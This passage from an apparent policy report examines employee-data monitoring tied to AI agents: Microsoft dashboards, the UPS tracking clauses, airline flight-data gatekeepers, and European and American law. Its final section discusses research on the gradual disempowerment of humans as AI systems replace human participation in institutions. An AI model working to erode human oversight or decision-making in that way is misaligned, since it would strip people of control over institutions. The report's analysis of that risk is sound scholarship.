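Rounding the averages to one decimal place doesn't hide the sixth person's count, because retries are whole numbers and only totals of 18 and 12 fit. Rounding to whole numbers would help, because the reports would show 3 and 2, and the sixth person could have had anything from 3 to 12 retries.

If a developer withdraws consent and the company recalculates last week's average without them, it accidentally reveals that developer's number to anyone who compares the old and new averages. The developer is unlikely to find out, since both reports look ordinary.

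A company can prevent this by publishing one fixed set of groups that don't overlap. It can also add random noise to the results, a method called differential privacy. If each person's count is capped at ten and the strength of the protection is set to a common value, the noise in an average over six people has a standard deviation of about 2.4. That is nearly as large as the average of 3.0, so the figure would be useless for a team that small. For 600 people the noise falls to about 0.02, so the method works well for a large company's overall figures.

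The employer often controls the minimum group size as well. Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard, which reports on the use of Microsoft's AI assistant, requires ten people in a group by default, but the customer's administrator can lower this to five. The administrator can also exclude people from the averages, such as for legal or ethical reasons. Anyone who could get figures for the same past week with and without a person could work out that person's figures by subtraction. This would be a clumsy method, because an exclusion takes days to take effect.

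According to GitHub's *Team-level Copilot usage metrics now available via API* (2026), customers calculate a team's figures by matching a list of its members, including their logins, to a report on each user and adding up the results. Whoever calculates the team's average therefore already has each member's numbers and doesn't need to work them out by subtraction. In July, GitHub (2026) added counts of each person's sessions, requests, prompts and tokens in its Copilot app.

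### Microsoft's Productivity Score

In 2020 Microsoft offered companies a tool called Productivity Score, which rated an organisation from 0 to 800 on eight measures, such as communication, meetings and network connections. A preview version also showed the activity of named employees over 28 days. For example, it showed on how many days an employee had sent e-mails or used chat, according to ITPro's *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash*. TechRadar's *Microsoft turns down individual tracking in workplace software following outcry* reports that this individual view alarmed the privacy researcher Wolfie Christl.

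After about a week of criticism, Microsoft (2020) removed users' names from the score. The five measures of how people worked would now show only totals for the whole organisation, while three technical measures would keep device identifiers so that support staff could fix the devices. Microsoft promised that nobody at a customer organisation could use the product to see how an individual used its apps. It also said it had never designed the score to rate individuals and that it aimed to help companies get more out of the software.

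Microsoft renamed the product Adoption Score in 2022. *Microsoft Adoption Score Product Replaces Productivity Score* (Mackie, 2022) quotes the company repeating the promise in almost the same words, and Microsoft's current guide still describes every insight in the product as organisational. Going by these documents, the limit has held for six years in the product it was written for. Because Microsoft sells the product widely, outsiders could find out what it did and complain, which they usually can't do with a dashboard an employer builds for itself.

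But the promise covered only that product, and other Microsoft reports do show individual activity. Microsoft's usage report for Copilot Chat, which covers people without a full Copilot licence, lists how many prompts each person sent, on how many days, and when they last used it in each app. The report hides names by default, but a customer can choose to display them.

The Copilot Dashboard can also export up to six months of weekly figures for each person. Microsoft replaces names with anonymous IDs but includes each person's organisation and, if the employer has supplied it, job function. One column counts how often the person asked Copilot for coaching on an e-mail. The export is on by default for people with access to company-wide data, but managers who can see only their own teams can't use it, according to Microsoft's *Data export public preview for Copilot metrics in the Copilot dashboard*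 (2025). Microsoft's *User-day export for Copilot dashboard metrics in public preview* (2026) describes a newer version with daily figures for the past 28 days, the same period the named view covered in 2020.

An anonymous ID protects people only if nobody can recognise them from the rest of the data. Suppose a department has four lawyers, and only one was on holiday for the first two weeks of March. If only one of the lawyers' IDs shows no activity in those weeks, anyone who remembers the holiday can read that lawyer's figures for the other 24 weeks.

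Microsoft may not keep limiting the export to data with names removed. Its *Identifiable Export metrics in the Copilot Dashboard* (2026), a product plan from June, describes an identifiable export that administrators could turn on. Microsoft planned to release it in August, but the plan is not evidence that it did. In July, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot spend and usage insights in Copilot Analytics* (2026) announced a preview that shows AI spending and use to managers with at least five direct reports. It is off by default, and the customer's privacy settings control what managers can see.

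Employers have an ordinary reason to want such data, since a company can't take back unused AI licences without knowing who isn't using them. The criticism in 2020 led Microsoft to change one product, but customers still wanted to know who was using its software, and AI has since made that information more useful to them.

### The UPS contract

UPS delivery drivers carry handheld scanners, and the company also receives data from their vehicles, such as location. Over several contracts, their union, the Teamsters, has negotiated limits on how UPS can use this data. The current limits are in Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), the text the two sides agreed in July of that year for a contract running to 2028. UPS may not discipline an employee "based solely upon information received from GPS, telematics" or a later system that tracks movements similarly. The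 previous wording protected only drivers, and only from dismissal.

The main exception is dishonesty, which the contract defines as an intentional act or omission meant to defraud the company. This exception is sensible because if a driver records a delivery attempt at a house they never visited, the truck's location may be the only evidence.

The word "solely" lets UPS use the data alongside other evidence. If GPS data show a truck parked for an hour, a supervisor can watch the driver the next day and use what they see as corroboration. So the clause limits what UPS can use as proof but doesn't stop it from using the data to decide whom to investigate.

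The contract also bars UPS from issuing a warning based solely on tracking data unless the employee has already had verbal counselling about the same infraction. That seems to allow such a warning the second time, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on discipline. This may be because the main clause used to cover only dismissals, so a separate rule for warnings made sense.

The limits on cameras are easier to check. UPS can't use its forward-facing cameras for discipline. It has to disable any camera that faces the driver and, on request, give the union evidence that the camera is disabled. Sensors that face the driver may sound an alert about distracted driving and help identify new drivers who need coaching, but UPS can't use them in a disciplinary process.

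In a summary for members, the Teamsters (2023) said the new clause prevents "any discipline based solely on technology" but didn't mention the dishonesty exception, which has caused much of the conflict. *Technology Harassment and "Dishonesty"*, by Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a reform group within the union, reports that UPS fired drivers for dishonesty or falsifying records even though an earlier contract required an intent to defraud. According to TDU's *No Protection from New Technology and Production Harassment*, managers asked drivers about packages they had recorded wrongly, then fired them for "lying" if they gave the wrong answer. The 2023 text addresses this tactic by stating that failing to remember what the technology shows is not in itself dishonesty.

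UPS managers have also gone against more specific limits. TDU's *Language Needed to Protect UPS Drivers from Spy Technology* describes a driver who cut his lunch short to avoid missing deliveries to businesses. Managers fired him after seeing activity on his scanner during the break, although the contract barred them from using scanner data to discipline anyone for taking too much personal time.

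TDU campaigned for stronger contract language, so it had a reason to publicise failures. Its reports describe what managers tried to do but don't show how often the union got the decisions reversed. No arbitration ruling on the 2023 wording appears to be public. Panels with equal numbers of company and union representatives hear disputes, and deadlocked cases can go to an outside arbitrator, whose decision is binding. It is therefore too early to say that the new clause has held, but TDU's reports suggest that the older ones often didn't stop managers from trying.

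The clause provides for a meeting between the two sides' chief negotiators about any alleged misuse of tracking data, but it sets no fine. UPS accepted a sentence admitting that "there have been problems" in the past. The 2023 contract raised the possible penalty for harassment from three days' pay to five, but a driver would get this only if the misuse counted as harassment. The more useful remedy is that a grievance panel or an arbitrator can overturn the discipline.

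A driver is also much more likely to notice a breach than an engineer who gets a disappointing review. UPS has to discipline the driver openly, and the union can demand to see the evidence. The contract bases many assignments on seniority, so managers have fewer chances to act on the data secretly.

### Pilots' flight data

Many airlines collect and analyse data from routine flights to find dangerous habits or procedures before they cause an accident. In the United States this is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). AVweb's *FOQA* explains that such programmes met resistance because people feared punishment based on the data. They worried that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, would take action against them, and that the data would be made public or used in lawsuits.

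FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) introduced a rule, 14 CFR 13.401, that addresses the first of these fears. The FAA will not use data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The rule covers a pilot who misjudges a landing but may not cover one who knowingly breaks a safety rule. Airlines don't have to run a programme or get it approved, but the protection doesn't apply without approval, according to *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program*.

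The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) also restricts public disclosure of information that the agency receives from approved programmes. Neither measure guarantees that an airline can keep its data out of a civil lawsuit.

The federal rule also restricts only the FAA, not the airline as an employer. Pilots' protection from the airline comes mainly from its agreement with them and from a gatekeeper, who is usually a pilot from the union. Only the gatekeeper can link a recording to the crew. If analysts see that a plane came in too fast, they ask the gatekeeper to find out why. The gatekeeper contacts the pilots and reports their explanation without naming them.

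To get around this, an airline would need the gatekeeper's help or another way to identify the crew. Identifying the crew may be easy if the analysts can see the flight number and date, because the airline knows who was on duty. The separation therefore works only if the programme also hides those details.

Airlines benefit from this restraint because the data show what a plane did but often not why. Suppose 40 flights in a month approach the same airport too fast. The pilots might explain that air traffic controllers keep them high for too long, which leaves too little distance to slow down. The airline can then raise the problem with the controllers without knowing any pilot's name. If pilots expected punishment, they would have less reason to talk, and the airline might miss a problem that could cause a crash.

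The rule has lasted 25 years, which suggests that the FAA has found it workable. Its survival is weaker evidence that airlines follow it, because they usually discipline pilots in private and a breach might never become public. But an airline manager who wants a pilot's name has to ask the gatekeeper, a union member, so at least one other person knows about the request, whereas a manager at an ordinary company can open a dashboard alone.

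### Who holds the names and what a breach costs

| | Microsoft's Productivity Score | UPS tracking data | Airline flight data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can link the data to a person | Nobody through this product, but customers can through others | UPS | The union's gatekeeper |
| Who could break the limit | Microsoft, by changing the product | UPS managers | The FAA, or an airline that gets around the gatekeeper |
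| Who would probably notice | Customers and outside critics | The employee and the union | The pilot, and the gatekeeper if asked for a name |
| Cost of a breach | Bad publicity | A grievance and possibly reversed discipline | Loss of pilots' cooperation, and a legal defence for the pilot if the FAA breaks its rule |
| Workers' bargaining power | None over Microsoft | A large union | A union with a role in the programme |
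| What the company gains by keeping to the limit | Customers' trust | Fewer disputes with the union | Explanations that can prevent accidents |

Three cases can't establish which of these features is decisive. In the airline programmes, a union member holds the names, pilots have bargaining power and the airline needs their explanations, and any one of these might be the main reason the limits have held. The evidence also differs by case, consisting mostly of product documents for Microsoft, complaints from a reform group for UPS, and the survival of a federal rule for the airlines.

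The comparison between UPS and the airlines is still suggestive. Both workforces have unions, but UPS managers can see a named driver's data before arguing about whether an exception applies, while an airline has to argue before it gets the name. This is close to Crémer's point that an employer has to make it hard for itself to look at the data. But UPS also uses its data to catch fraud, which requires names, while an airline can fix many safety problems without them.

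Software companies could copy the gatekeeper. Few American engineers have a union to appoint one, but an elected colleague or an outside firm could hold the secret that turns developers' names into codes, and contact an engineer when an agent's failures needed explaining. The company would have a reason to agree if it wanted frank accounts of failed attempts more than it wanted a ranking. The gatekeeper would also have to hold the transcripts, because an engineer's prompts, project names and file paths may make it obvious who wrote them even when the name is hidden. In some countries, works councils and data protection law give employees other ways to limit monitoring.

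## What does the law forbid?

Few laws forbid employers to judge people by records of their work. European law mostly governs how employers do this, including what they tell staff when they collect the data, how long they keep it and, in Germany, whether elected staff representatives have agreed. American law restricts employers less, and they mainly risk liability when a decision based on the data discriminates or penalises someone for taking protected leave.

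The best guide to the European rules is a long French dispute over Amazon's warehouse scanners, in which a regulator and then a court reviewed the company's metrics one by one.

### Amazon's scanners in France

In December 2023 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the Amazon subsidiary that runs the company's large French warehouses €32 million. Amazon used workers' scans to measure each person's productivity, quality of work and inactivity. The CNIL applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which protects employees as well as customers.

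CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) lists three indicators that the authority considered illegal:

- "Stow Machine Gun" reported an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" reported scanners that had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" reported gaps of one to ten minutes.

Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal ground for each use of personal data. Consent rarely qualifies, because employees can't easily refuse their boss, so Amazon relied on its "legitimate interest" in running the warehouses. This ground applies only if the employer needs the data for its purpose and the intrusion on workers doesn't outweigh its interest. The authority accepted that Amazon's business could justify the scanners, but it thought these three indicators were too intrusive, because workers might have to explain every pause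 and supervisors already had many other live figures.

Despite the size of the fine, the authority accepted some uses of the data. Supervisors could use live data to help someone who was struggling or move people to a busier task. Amazon could also appraise workers from their scans, although the authority thought weekly statistics on each person would be enough. It objected to Amazon keeping all the detail for 31 days. A worker who handles 200 items an hour, seven hours a day, generates about 29,000 timed scans in 21 working days, compared with four or five sets of weekly statistics.

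Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which ruled on 23 December 2025. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from an association of supreme administrative courts, reports that the judges found the indicators lawful but agreed that Amazon had kept them too long.

| Use of the scanner data | Authority, 2023 | Court, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Live data to help or reassign workers | Accepted | Not overturned |
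| Weekly statistics on each worker for appraisals | Accepted | Not overturned |
| Reporting items scanned too quickly | Rejected | Accepted |
| Reporting long idle periods | Rejected | Accepted |
| Reporting short gaps | Rejected | Accepted |
| Keeping all the indicators for 31 days | Rejected | Rejected |
| Fine | €32 million | €15 million |

PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* gives the court's reasons. The court found that the speed indicator was used to detect mistakes and did not force anybody to work faster, and that the idle indicator ignored shorter pauses and did not govern legally required breaks. It also described the third indicator more narrowly than the authority had, as covering only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. But Amazon could not prove, as required, that it needed to store each indicator for the full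 31 days.

French employers can, within limits, measure idle time and use scanner statistics in appraisals. Articles that mention only the original fine give the opposite impression.

### When the purpose changes

The authority treated appraisal as one of the existing uses of Amazon's scans and did not accuse the company of changing their purpose. A change would have brought in another rule, purpose limitation. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, employers must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists what an employer has to consider when it wants to use data for something new:

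- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, such as whether they reveal someone's health
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The employer can skip this test if the person validly consents or a suitable law permits the new use. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customers' data into a test database. The court looked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the two purposes, and considered what customers could reasonably expect.

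Anna's boss checked the parking garage's log to find out when she had arrived. In Europe, that might have struggled to pass this test, because letting cars into a garage has little to do with checking attendance, and the check led to probation. The boss might have found it easier to defend using the log once to check a suspicious e-mail than comparing the log with everyone's working hours every day.

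Employers can largely avoid the test by naming more purposes at the start. "Improving the business" is too vague, but a company could tell staff from the first day that it will use an AI agent's logs for cost control, training and appraisals. It would then have no change of purpose to justify, so purpose limitation protects workers most when their employer named only narrow purposes. The company would still need a legitimate interest and could keep only the data it needed, but those requirements might not rule out a weekly retry count for each engineer, which looks a lot like the statistics that the French authority accepted for appraisals.

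### Works councils in Germany

German employees can elect a works council, which negotiates with the employer over working conditions. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say in the introduction and use of technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. Germany's Federal Labour Court has held since the 1970s that this covers any device capable of monitoring staff, whatever the employer intends. The employer can't go ahead without the council's agreement. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

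The court has applied the rule broadly. In 2016 it included a blood donation service's Facebook page, because visitors could post comments about individual employees, and in 2018 it included attendance records in an ordinary spreadsheet. But the employer has to be able to access the data. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see what they did there. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a company account whose logs go to an administrator.

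A rule based on what a system can do matters most when the system's purpose later changes. If a company installs a retry log only to control costs, a rule based on intention would not apply, and the data would already exist by the time a manager wanted them for appraisals. Under the German rule, the company needs the council's agreement before it collects anything, so the council can ask for deletion dates, a minimum group size or a ban on use in appraisals. The council's right also covers how a system is used, so a new report that ranked engineers would need its agreement too.

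The rule has drawbacks. Nearly all modern software logs something about its users, so a works council can delay a tool that nobody wants to use for monitoring, or withhold consent to win an unrelated concession. Many smaller companies have no works council.

Breaching an agreement is also not always expensive. While testing Workday, a personnel system, one German employer sent its parent company more employee data than its agreement with the works council allowed, including salaries and home addresses. In 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded an employee €200 for the loss of control over the data.

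### The EU AI Act and intended purpose

The EU's AI Act relies on intention much more than the German rule does. Its only outright ban aimed specifically at workplaces and schools covers AI systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act classifies AI systems as "high-risk" if their intended purpose is to monitor or evaluate workers, decide on promotion or dismissal, or allocate tasks according to individual behaviour. These systems are legal but carry duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An employer has to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using one.

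These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the rules for employment systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) points out that employers may already have to consult staff under national law.

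Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a law firm's system that assigns work to lawyers based on their billing hours, past turnaround times and responsiveness to e-mail would be high-risk, even if a human made the final decision. A courier company's system that detects parcels going off route would not be high-risk if it alerts only the employee in charge, who can then fix the problem.

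The draft also excludes systems that compare a salesperson's results with the company average and show the comparison only to that person. The same reasoning should apply to an AI coach that shows engineers their own retries, as Hou and colleagues propose, provided management can't see them. Systems that log transactions solely to meet a legal obligation are outside the category too, as long as the employer doesn't also use them to judge staff.

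But a program that only adds up retries probably isn't an AI system under the Act, because simple counting involves no inference, so a manager could read the total and dismiss someone without using high-risk AI. The German court's rule applies even to a spreadsheet. The AI Act would apply if the company had an AI model read the traces and rate the engineers. If the company used a general-purpose assistant not sold for that job, it could also take on the provider's legal duties, because it would have changed the system's intended purpose.

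Gig workers have stronger protection on paper. The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and delivery services. It does not protect engineers employed by ordinary software companies. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It bans these companies from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while workers are not working or offering to work. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and workers can ask for an explanation and a review.

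In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management that would cover all workers. That month the Commission began consulting unions and employers about a planned Quality Jobs Act, which could include such rules. Neither step changed what employers may do. Only the Commission can propose the law, and Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it.

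### The United States

No general federal law stops an American employer from collecting work data for one reason and using it for another. Most employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including a poor score on a metric. A written promise not to use the data might sometimes count as a contract, but employers often state in their staff handbooks that nothing in them is a contract. A few states, including New York, require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring, but this requirement doesn't restrict how employers use the data.

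Workers therefore usually have to challenge the effect of the decision. Federal law bars discrimination based on race, sex, age, disability and some other characteristics, and employers can't count protected family or medical leave against someone. This is why the laid-off Meta employees built their case largely around leave.

A metric can cause illegal discrimination without including any protected characteristic. Suppose an engineer with a hand injury dictates requests to an AI agent, and the dictation software often makes transcription errors. The engineer's retry count rises because of a disability, and a manager who judges the engineer by that count without considering the cause may break the law. It may be legal, however, to use an equally misleading count against an engineer who has no disability.

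Some rules on unintentional discrimination have become harder to enforce. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about policies that look neutral but hurt one group more than another. Employees can still bring such cases themselves.

California comes closest to purpose limitation. Since 2023, its consumer privacy law has fully covered employees of larger companies. A company may use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context in which it was collected. Employees can't sue over a breach of this rule, so they depend on the state to enforce it.

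California also has anti-discrimination regulations for automated employment decisions, in force since 1 October 2025 (CDF Labor Law, 2026). They require employers to keep the data behind those decisions for four years. The French court thought 31 days was too long to keep Amazon's indicators, but a worker trying to prove discrimination needs the old records.

California's legislature has twice passed a "No Robo Bosses Act". The first version, SB 7, would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. Newsom shared the concern about unregulated AI decisions but, according to HR Dive, objected that the bill required businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" to give notice and did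 not directly address misuse.

Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, followed it with SB 947 in 2026. California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) describes a similar ban on relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If a system was the main evaluator, a human would have to review and corroborate the decision, according to Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). Workers could also ask for the data behind the decision. CDF Labor Law puts the possible civil penalty at $500 and notes that the state's labour commissioner could also seek remedies such as reinstatement.

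The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney announced that SB 947 had passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, and had gone to the governor. The bill could still be vetoed, as SB 7 was. In June, Marr (2026) reported in *Punching In* that other bills, including measures on worker surveillance, had also survived an earlier deadline that year.

The word "solely" would limit SB 947 much as it limits the UPS contract. A manager who looks at a retry count, reads some of the engineer's work and then decides to dismiss the engineer hasn't relied solely on software.

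### A retry count in a dismissal

Suppose a company starts recording each engineer's retries in January and tells staff that it wants to control spending on AI agents. In November it dismisses an engineer for poor performance, citing a retry count twice the team's average.

| Rules | Recording retries to control costs | Using the count in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Legal if the company informs staff and keeps only what it needs | Probably incompatible with the stated purpose |
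| German works council right | Needs the council's agreement | Needs an agreement that covers this use |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No high-risk duties for a simple count | High-risk duties if an AI system evaluates the engineer |
| Platform Work Directive | Doesn't apply to this engineer | Doesn't apply to this engineer |
| US federal law | No general limit | Legal unless it discriminates, penalises protected leave or breaks another specific law |
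| California's SB 947, as the legislature passed it | No general ban | A human must review the decision if an automated system was the main evaluator |

The company would have trouble meeting several parts of the GDPR's compatibility test. Spending on agents is only loosely linked to an individual's ability, staff had no reason to expect this use, and dismissal is a severe consequence. The company could point out that retry counts are not especially sensitive. If it had replaced names with codes, it would have to explain why it linked the codes back to names. A regulator could fine the company, and the engineer could claim compensation, but neither would automatically undo the dismissal.

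In Germany, the company would also have to consult the works council before dismissing the engineer, or the dismissal would be void. A court might still consider the retry count over the engineer's objection. In a 2023 case, an employer used footage from a visible camera at a foundry gate to argue that a worker had left before a shift but still claimed pay for it. An agreement with the works council ruled out using the data that way, but the Federal Labour Court held that such an agreement couldn't stop judges from considering evidence of deliberate misconduct.

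The same court had been much stricter in 2017 with an employer that had secretly recorded a web developer's keystrokes without a concrete suspicion of serious wrongdoing. The court refused to consider the recordings, and the developer won. An openly announced retry log resembles the gate camera more than the secret recording, but a high number of retries is not misconduct. The company would still have to prove that the engineer's work was poor enough to justify dismissal, and would normally have to give a warning first.

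An American company could often dismiss the engineer without proving any of this. If the engineer had recently taken medical leave, or had a disability that raised the count, the engineer could have a claim under federal law. Otherwise, the change of purpose would probably not give the engineer one.

The company in this example cites the count openly, but if it hadn't, a European engineer could demand a copy of the data and an explanation of what the company used it for. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can also learn when and why staff looked at their data, but usually not which employees looked. An American engineer would generally have to start a legal claim to get the same records.

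## Could this contribute to the gradual disempowerment of humans?

The engineer in that example loses a job because a manager decided to use a retry count. Some AI researchers worry about a much larger loss, which they call gradual disempowerment. They hypothesize that as AI replaces human participation, humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, until even managers, owners and governments have little say. This is a prediction, and the argument that workplace records could contribute to it depends on several steps, some much better supported than others.

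### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so most companies have to hire people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.

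If AI did most of the work, governments would depend less on their citizens. Governments funded by oil revenue already need their citizens less than those funded by taxes, and tend to be less responsive to them. The same could be true of a state funded by taxes on AI companies. Culture also depends on people, since an ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them. Such an ideology might survive if AI systems could spread it without human followers.

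None of this requires an AI that wants power. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may simply lose business to one that doesn't. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, similarly expect that replacing human managers with AI will come to seem inevitable because "to do otherwise courts immediate economic disadvantage". (Wang is the Alexandr Wang who now runs Meta's superintelligence team.)

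One institution might be able to correct another. If wages collapsed, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, and that the companies could spend their profits lobbying against the tax. Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* calls moving the problem between institutions this way a shell game, because each proposed fix relies on an institution that the same change is weakening.

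The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but decide a shrinking share of what happens. Suppose the spending that people control grows from 100 to 200 while the whole economy grows from 100 to 2,000. People can buy twice as much, but they direct only a tenth of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Workplace metrics are more relevant to relative disempowerment, at least at first. An overseer can earn a good salary for approving whatever an agent proposes and still have little influence.

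### From work records to a loss of control

Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies, and their argument does not depend on workplace records. Linking it to coordination metrics takes six steps. Different authors argue for most of these steps separately, but combining them is an inference.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Records capture how people do their jobs | Documented |
| The captured skill helps to replace them | Companies' plans and economic arguments, but few measured results |
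| Those who remain have less discretion | Mixed, mostly from interviews |
| Their power to refuse or bargain falls | An economic model and survey experiments |
| Managers also come to follow the metrics | A few cases and interviews |
| Nobody is able to change the system's goals | Arguments and a simulation, while current cases mostly point the other way |

A chain like this can be weak even if every step is likely. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 12% chance of holding. If the chain failed, humans could still lose influence in some other way, but workplace metrics would have less to do with it.

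### Turning skill into something the company owns

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) describes how AI suppliers ask companies for recordings of their best call-centre staff so that a model can copy how those staff solve problems. In the paper's survey of American workers, over 80% said they had expertise in project management or dealing with clients missing from their employer's documents and training materials. An AI agent's trace can capture some of this expertise.

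A promise not to use such records in appraisals does not prevent this. Meta could keep its promise not to use the keystroke recordings in appraisals and still use them to build agents that do its employees' jobs.

It is less certain whether the captured skill will replace people. AI assistants trained on the best call-centre workers have made less skilled colleagues more productive. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) suggest that AI could reduce the value of many people's expertise, but could also open well-paid occupations to people who lack the usual qualifications. They expect some of both, depending on how societies develop and deploy the technology. A company's own records may also be unimportant, because general AI models could become good enough at a job for employers to automate it without having logged anybody's work.

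The records can weaken workers even if nobody loses a job. Cullen and colleagues model this as a change in what the employer can do without an agreement. Suppose an engineer's work is worth 100 to a company that would get nothing if the post were empty. If the two sides are equally strong and the engineer has no other offer, they split the 100 and the engineer earns 50. Then suppose the company uses the engineer's traces to train an AI that could produce 60 alone. Only the other 40 now depends on reaching an agreement. The company keeps 80 in total, and the engineer gets half of the 40, or 20, which is 60% less pay for the same job.

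Workers who foresee this have a reason to hide what they know. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes an experiment from a 2026 version of the paper, with 971 people who take online surveys. Half saw a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of people's work, including their survey answers. In this group, 41% turned down $10 for their past survey data, compared with 25% of those whose video left this out. The result shows that people care about this use of their data, but not how many would resist it at work, since refusing an employer is much harder than refusing $10 from a survey company.

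In the model, workers can hurt the company so much by withholding knowledge that both sides would be better off if the company could commit to not training AI on the records. Workers in the 2025 survey most often favoured a different remedy, the right to sell their own data. But if ten engineers know the same techniques, one who refuses to sell can't stop the company from buying the knowledge from another, and the price falls towards zero. If the ten own the data jointly and refuse to sell, the company has nothing to train on. Collective ownership therefore works better than individual ownership in the model, although the model ignores disagreements within the group.

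Collective ownership requires workers to organise, which monitoring can make harder. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Steffens cited a study of Amazon's response to a union campaign at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. The study found that Amazon had monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them private. One aim of the monitoring was to find posts about complaints and planned strikes.

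### When judgement counts as a cost

The evidence on whether workers lose discretion is mixed. The crew members and recruiter in Lee and colleagues' interviews felt pressure to follow their software, but developers who used AI as a tool often gained autonomy. A coordination metric could increase or reduce workers' discretion, depending on how the company defines it. Because Zhu's coordination-cost ratio treats review as overhead, a manager can lower the ratio by giving people fewer decisions to check.

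*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes this mechanism in future governments, after AI has matched people at most intellectual work. Institutions treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and cut it. Experts leave or lose practice, which makes the remaining human judgement worse and the next cut easier to justify. Eventually officials still sign decisions but can't contest them. Sahoo adds that governments tend to neglect slow, invisible problems in favour of visible crises, so they would be unlikely to notice this loss in time.

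In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Giving people formal ways to contest decisions and guaranteeing attention for important problems delays this to between 25 and 35 years. These figures come from the paper's equations and don't measure any real institution. The feedback loop is more plausible than the dates, because people do get worse at work they no longer practise.

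Managers may be losing discretion too. The supervisors at naviHealth enforced a target based on a forecast. Tech Policy Press' *In weak job market middle managers increasingly forced to feign AI success*, based on interviews that began in spring 2025, describes middle managers who feared for their jobs and told their leaders that AI had written drafts they had written themselves after the tool failed. Their leaders may then give AI more work because of these false reports. But these managers were trying to please people above them, so the interviews are better evidence of a steep human hierarchy than of a system nobody controls.

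Managers can also slow the process down. Another article from the Harvard Business School AI Institute discusses technologies that improve a company's performance but reduce the authority of the managers who have to approve them. Those managers have a selfish reason to say no, and their refusal might help keep people in charge.

For the last step, *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical board that overrules its AI advisers and sees the share price fall because the AI had a better strategy. The profile expresses strong uncertainty about how likely such scenarios are. So far, companies have been able to change their metrics. Amazon shut down its leaderboard, the Chinese medical-device company halved its quota, and Microsoft removed users' names from its Productivity Score.

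### Keeping people on purpose

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), by researchers at an AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, proposes a test for companies to apply before they automate a role. The role has to pass five gates in order. Automation must bring a net benefit of at least 15%, and then the risk scores for lost know-how, reduced resilience, future regulation and damage to trust must each be below 0.70. The weighted average of these four scores must also be below 0.60. Depending on which gate a role fails, the company keeps the human, lets AI assist a human who decides, or lets AI do the work under human supervision.

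The score for lost know-how is

**0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality**

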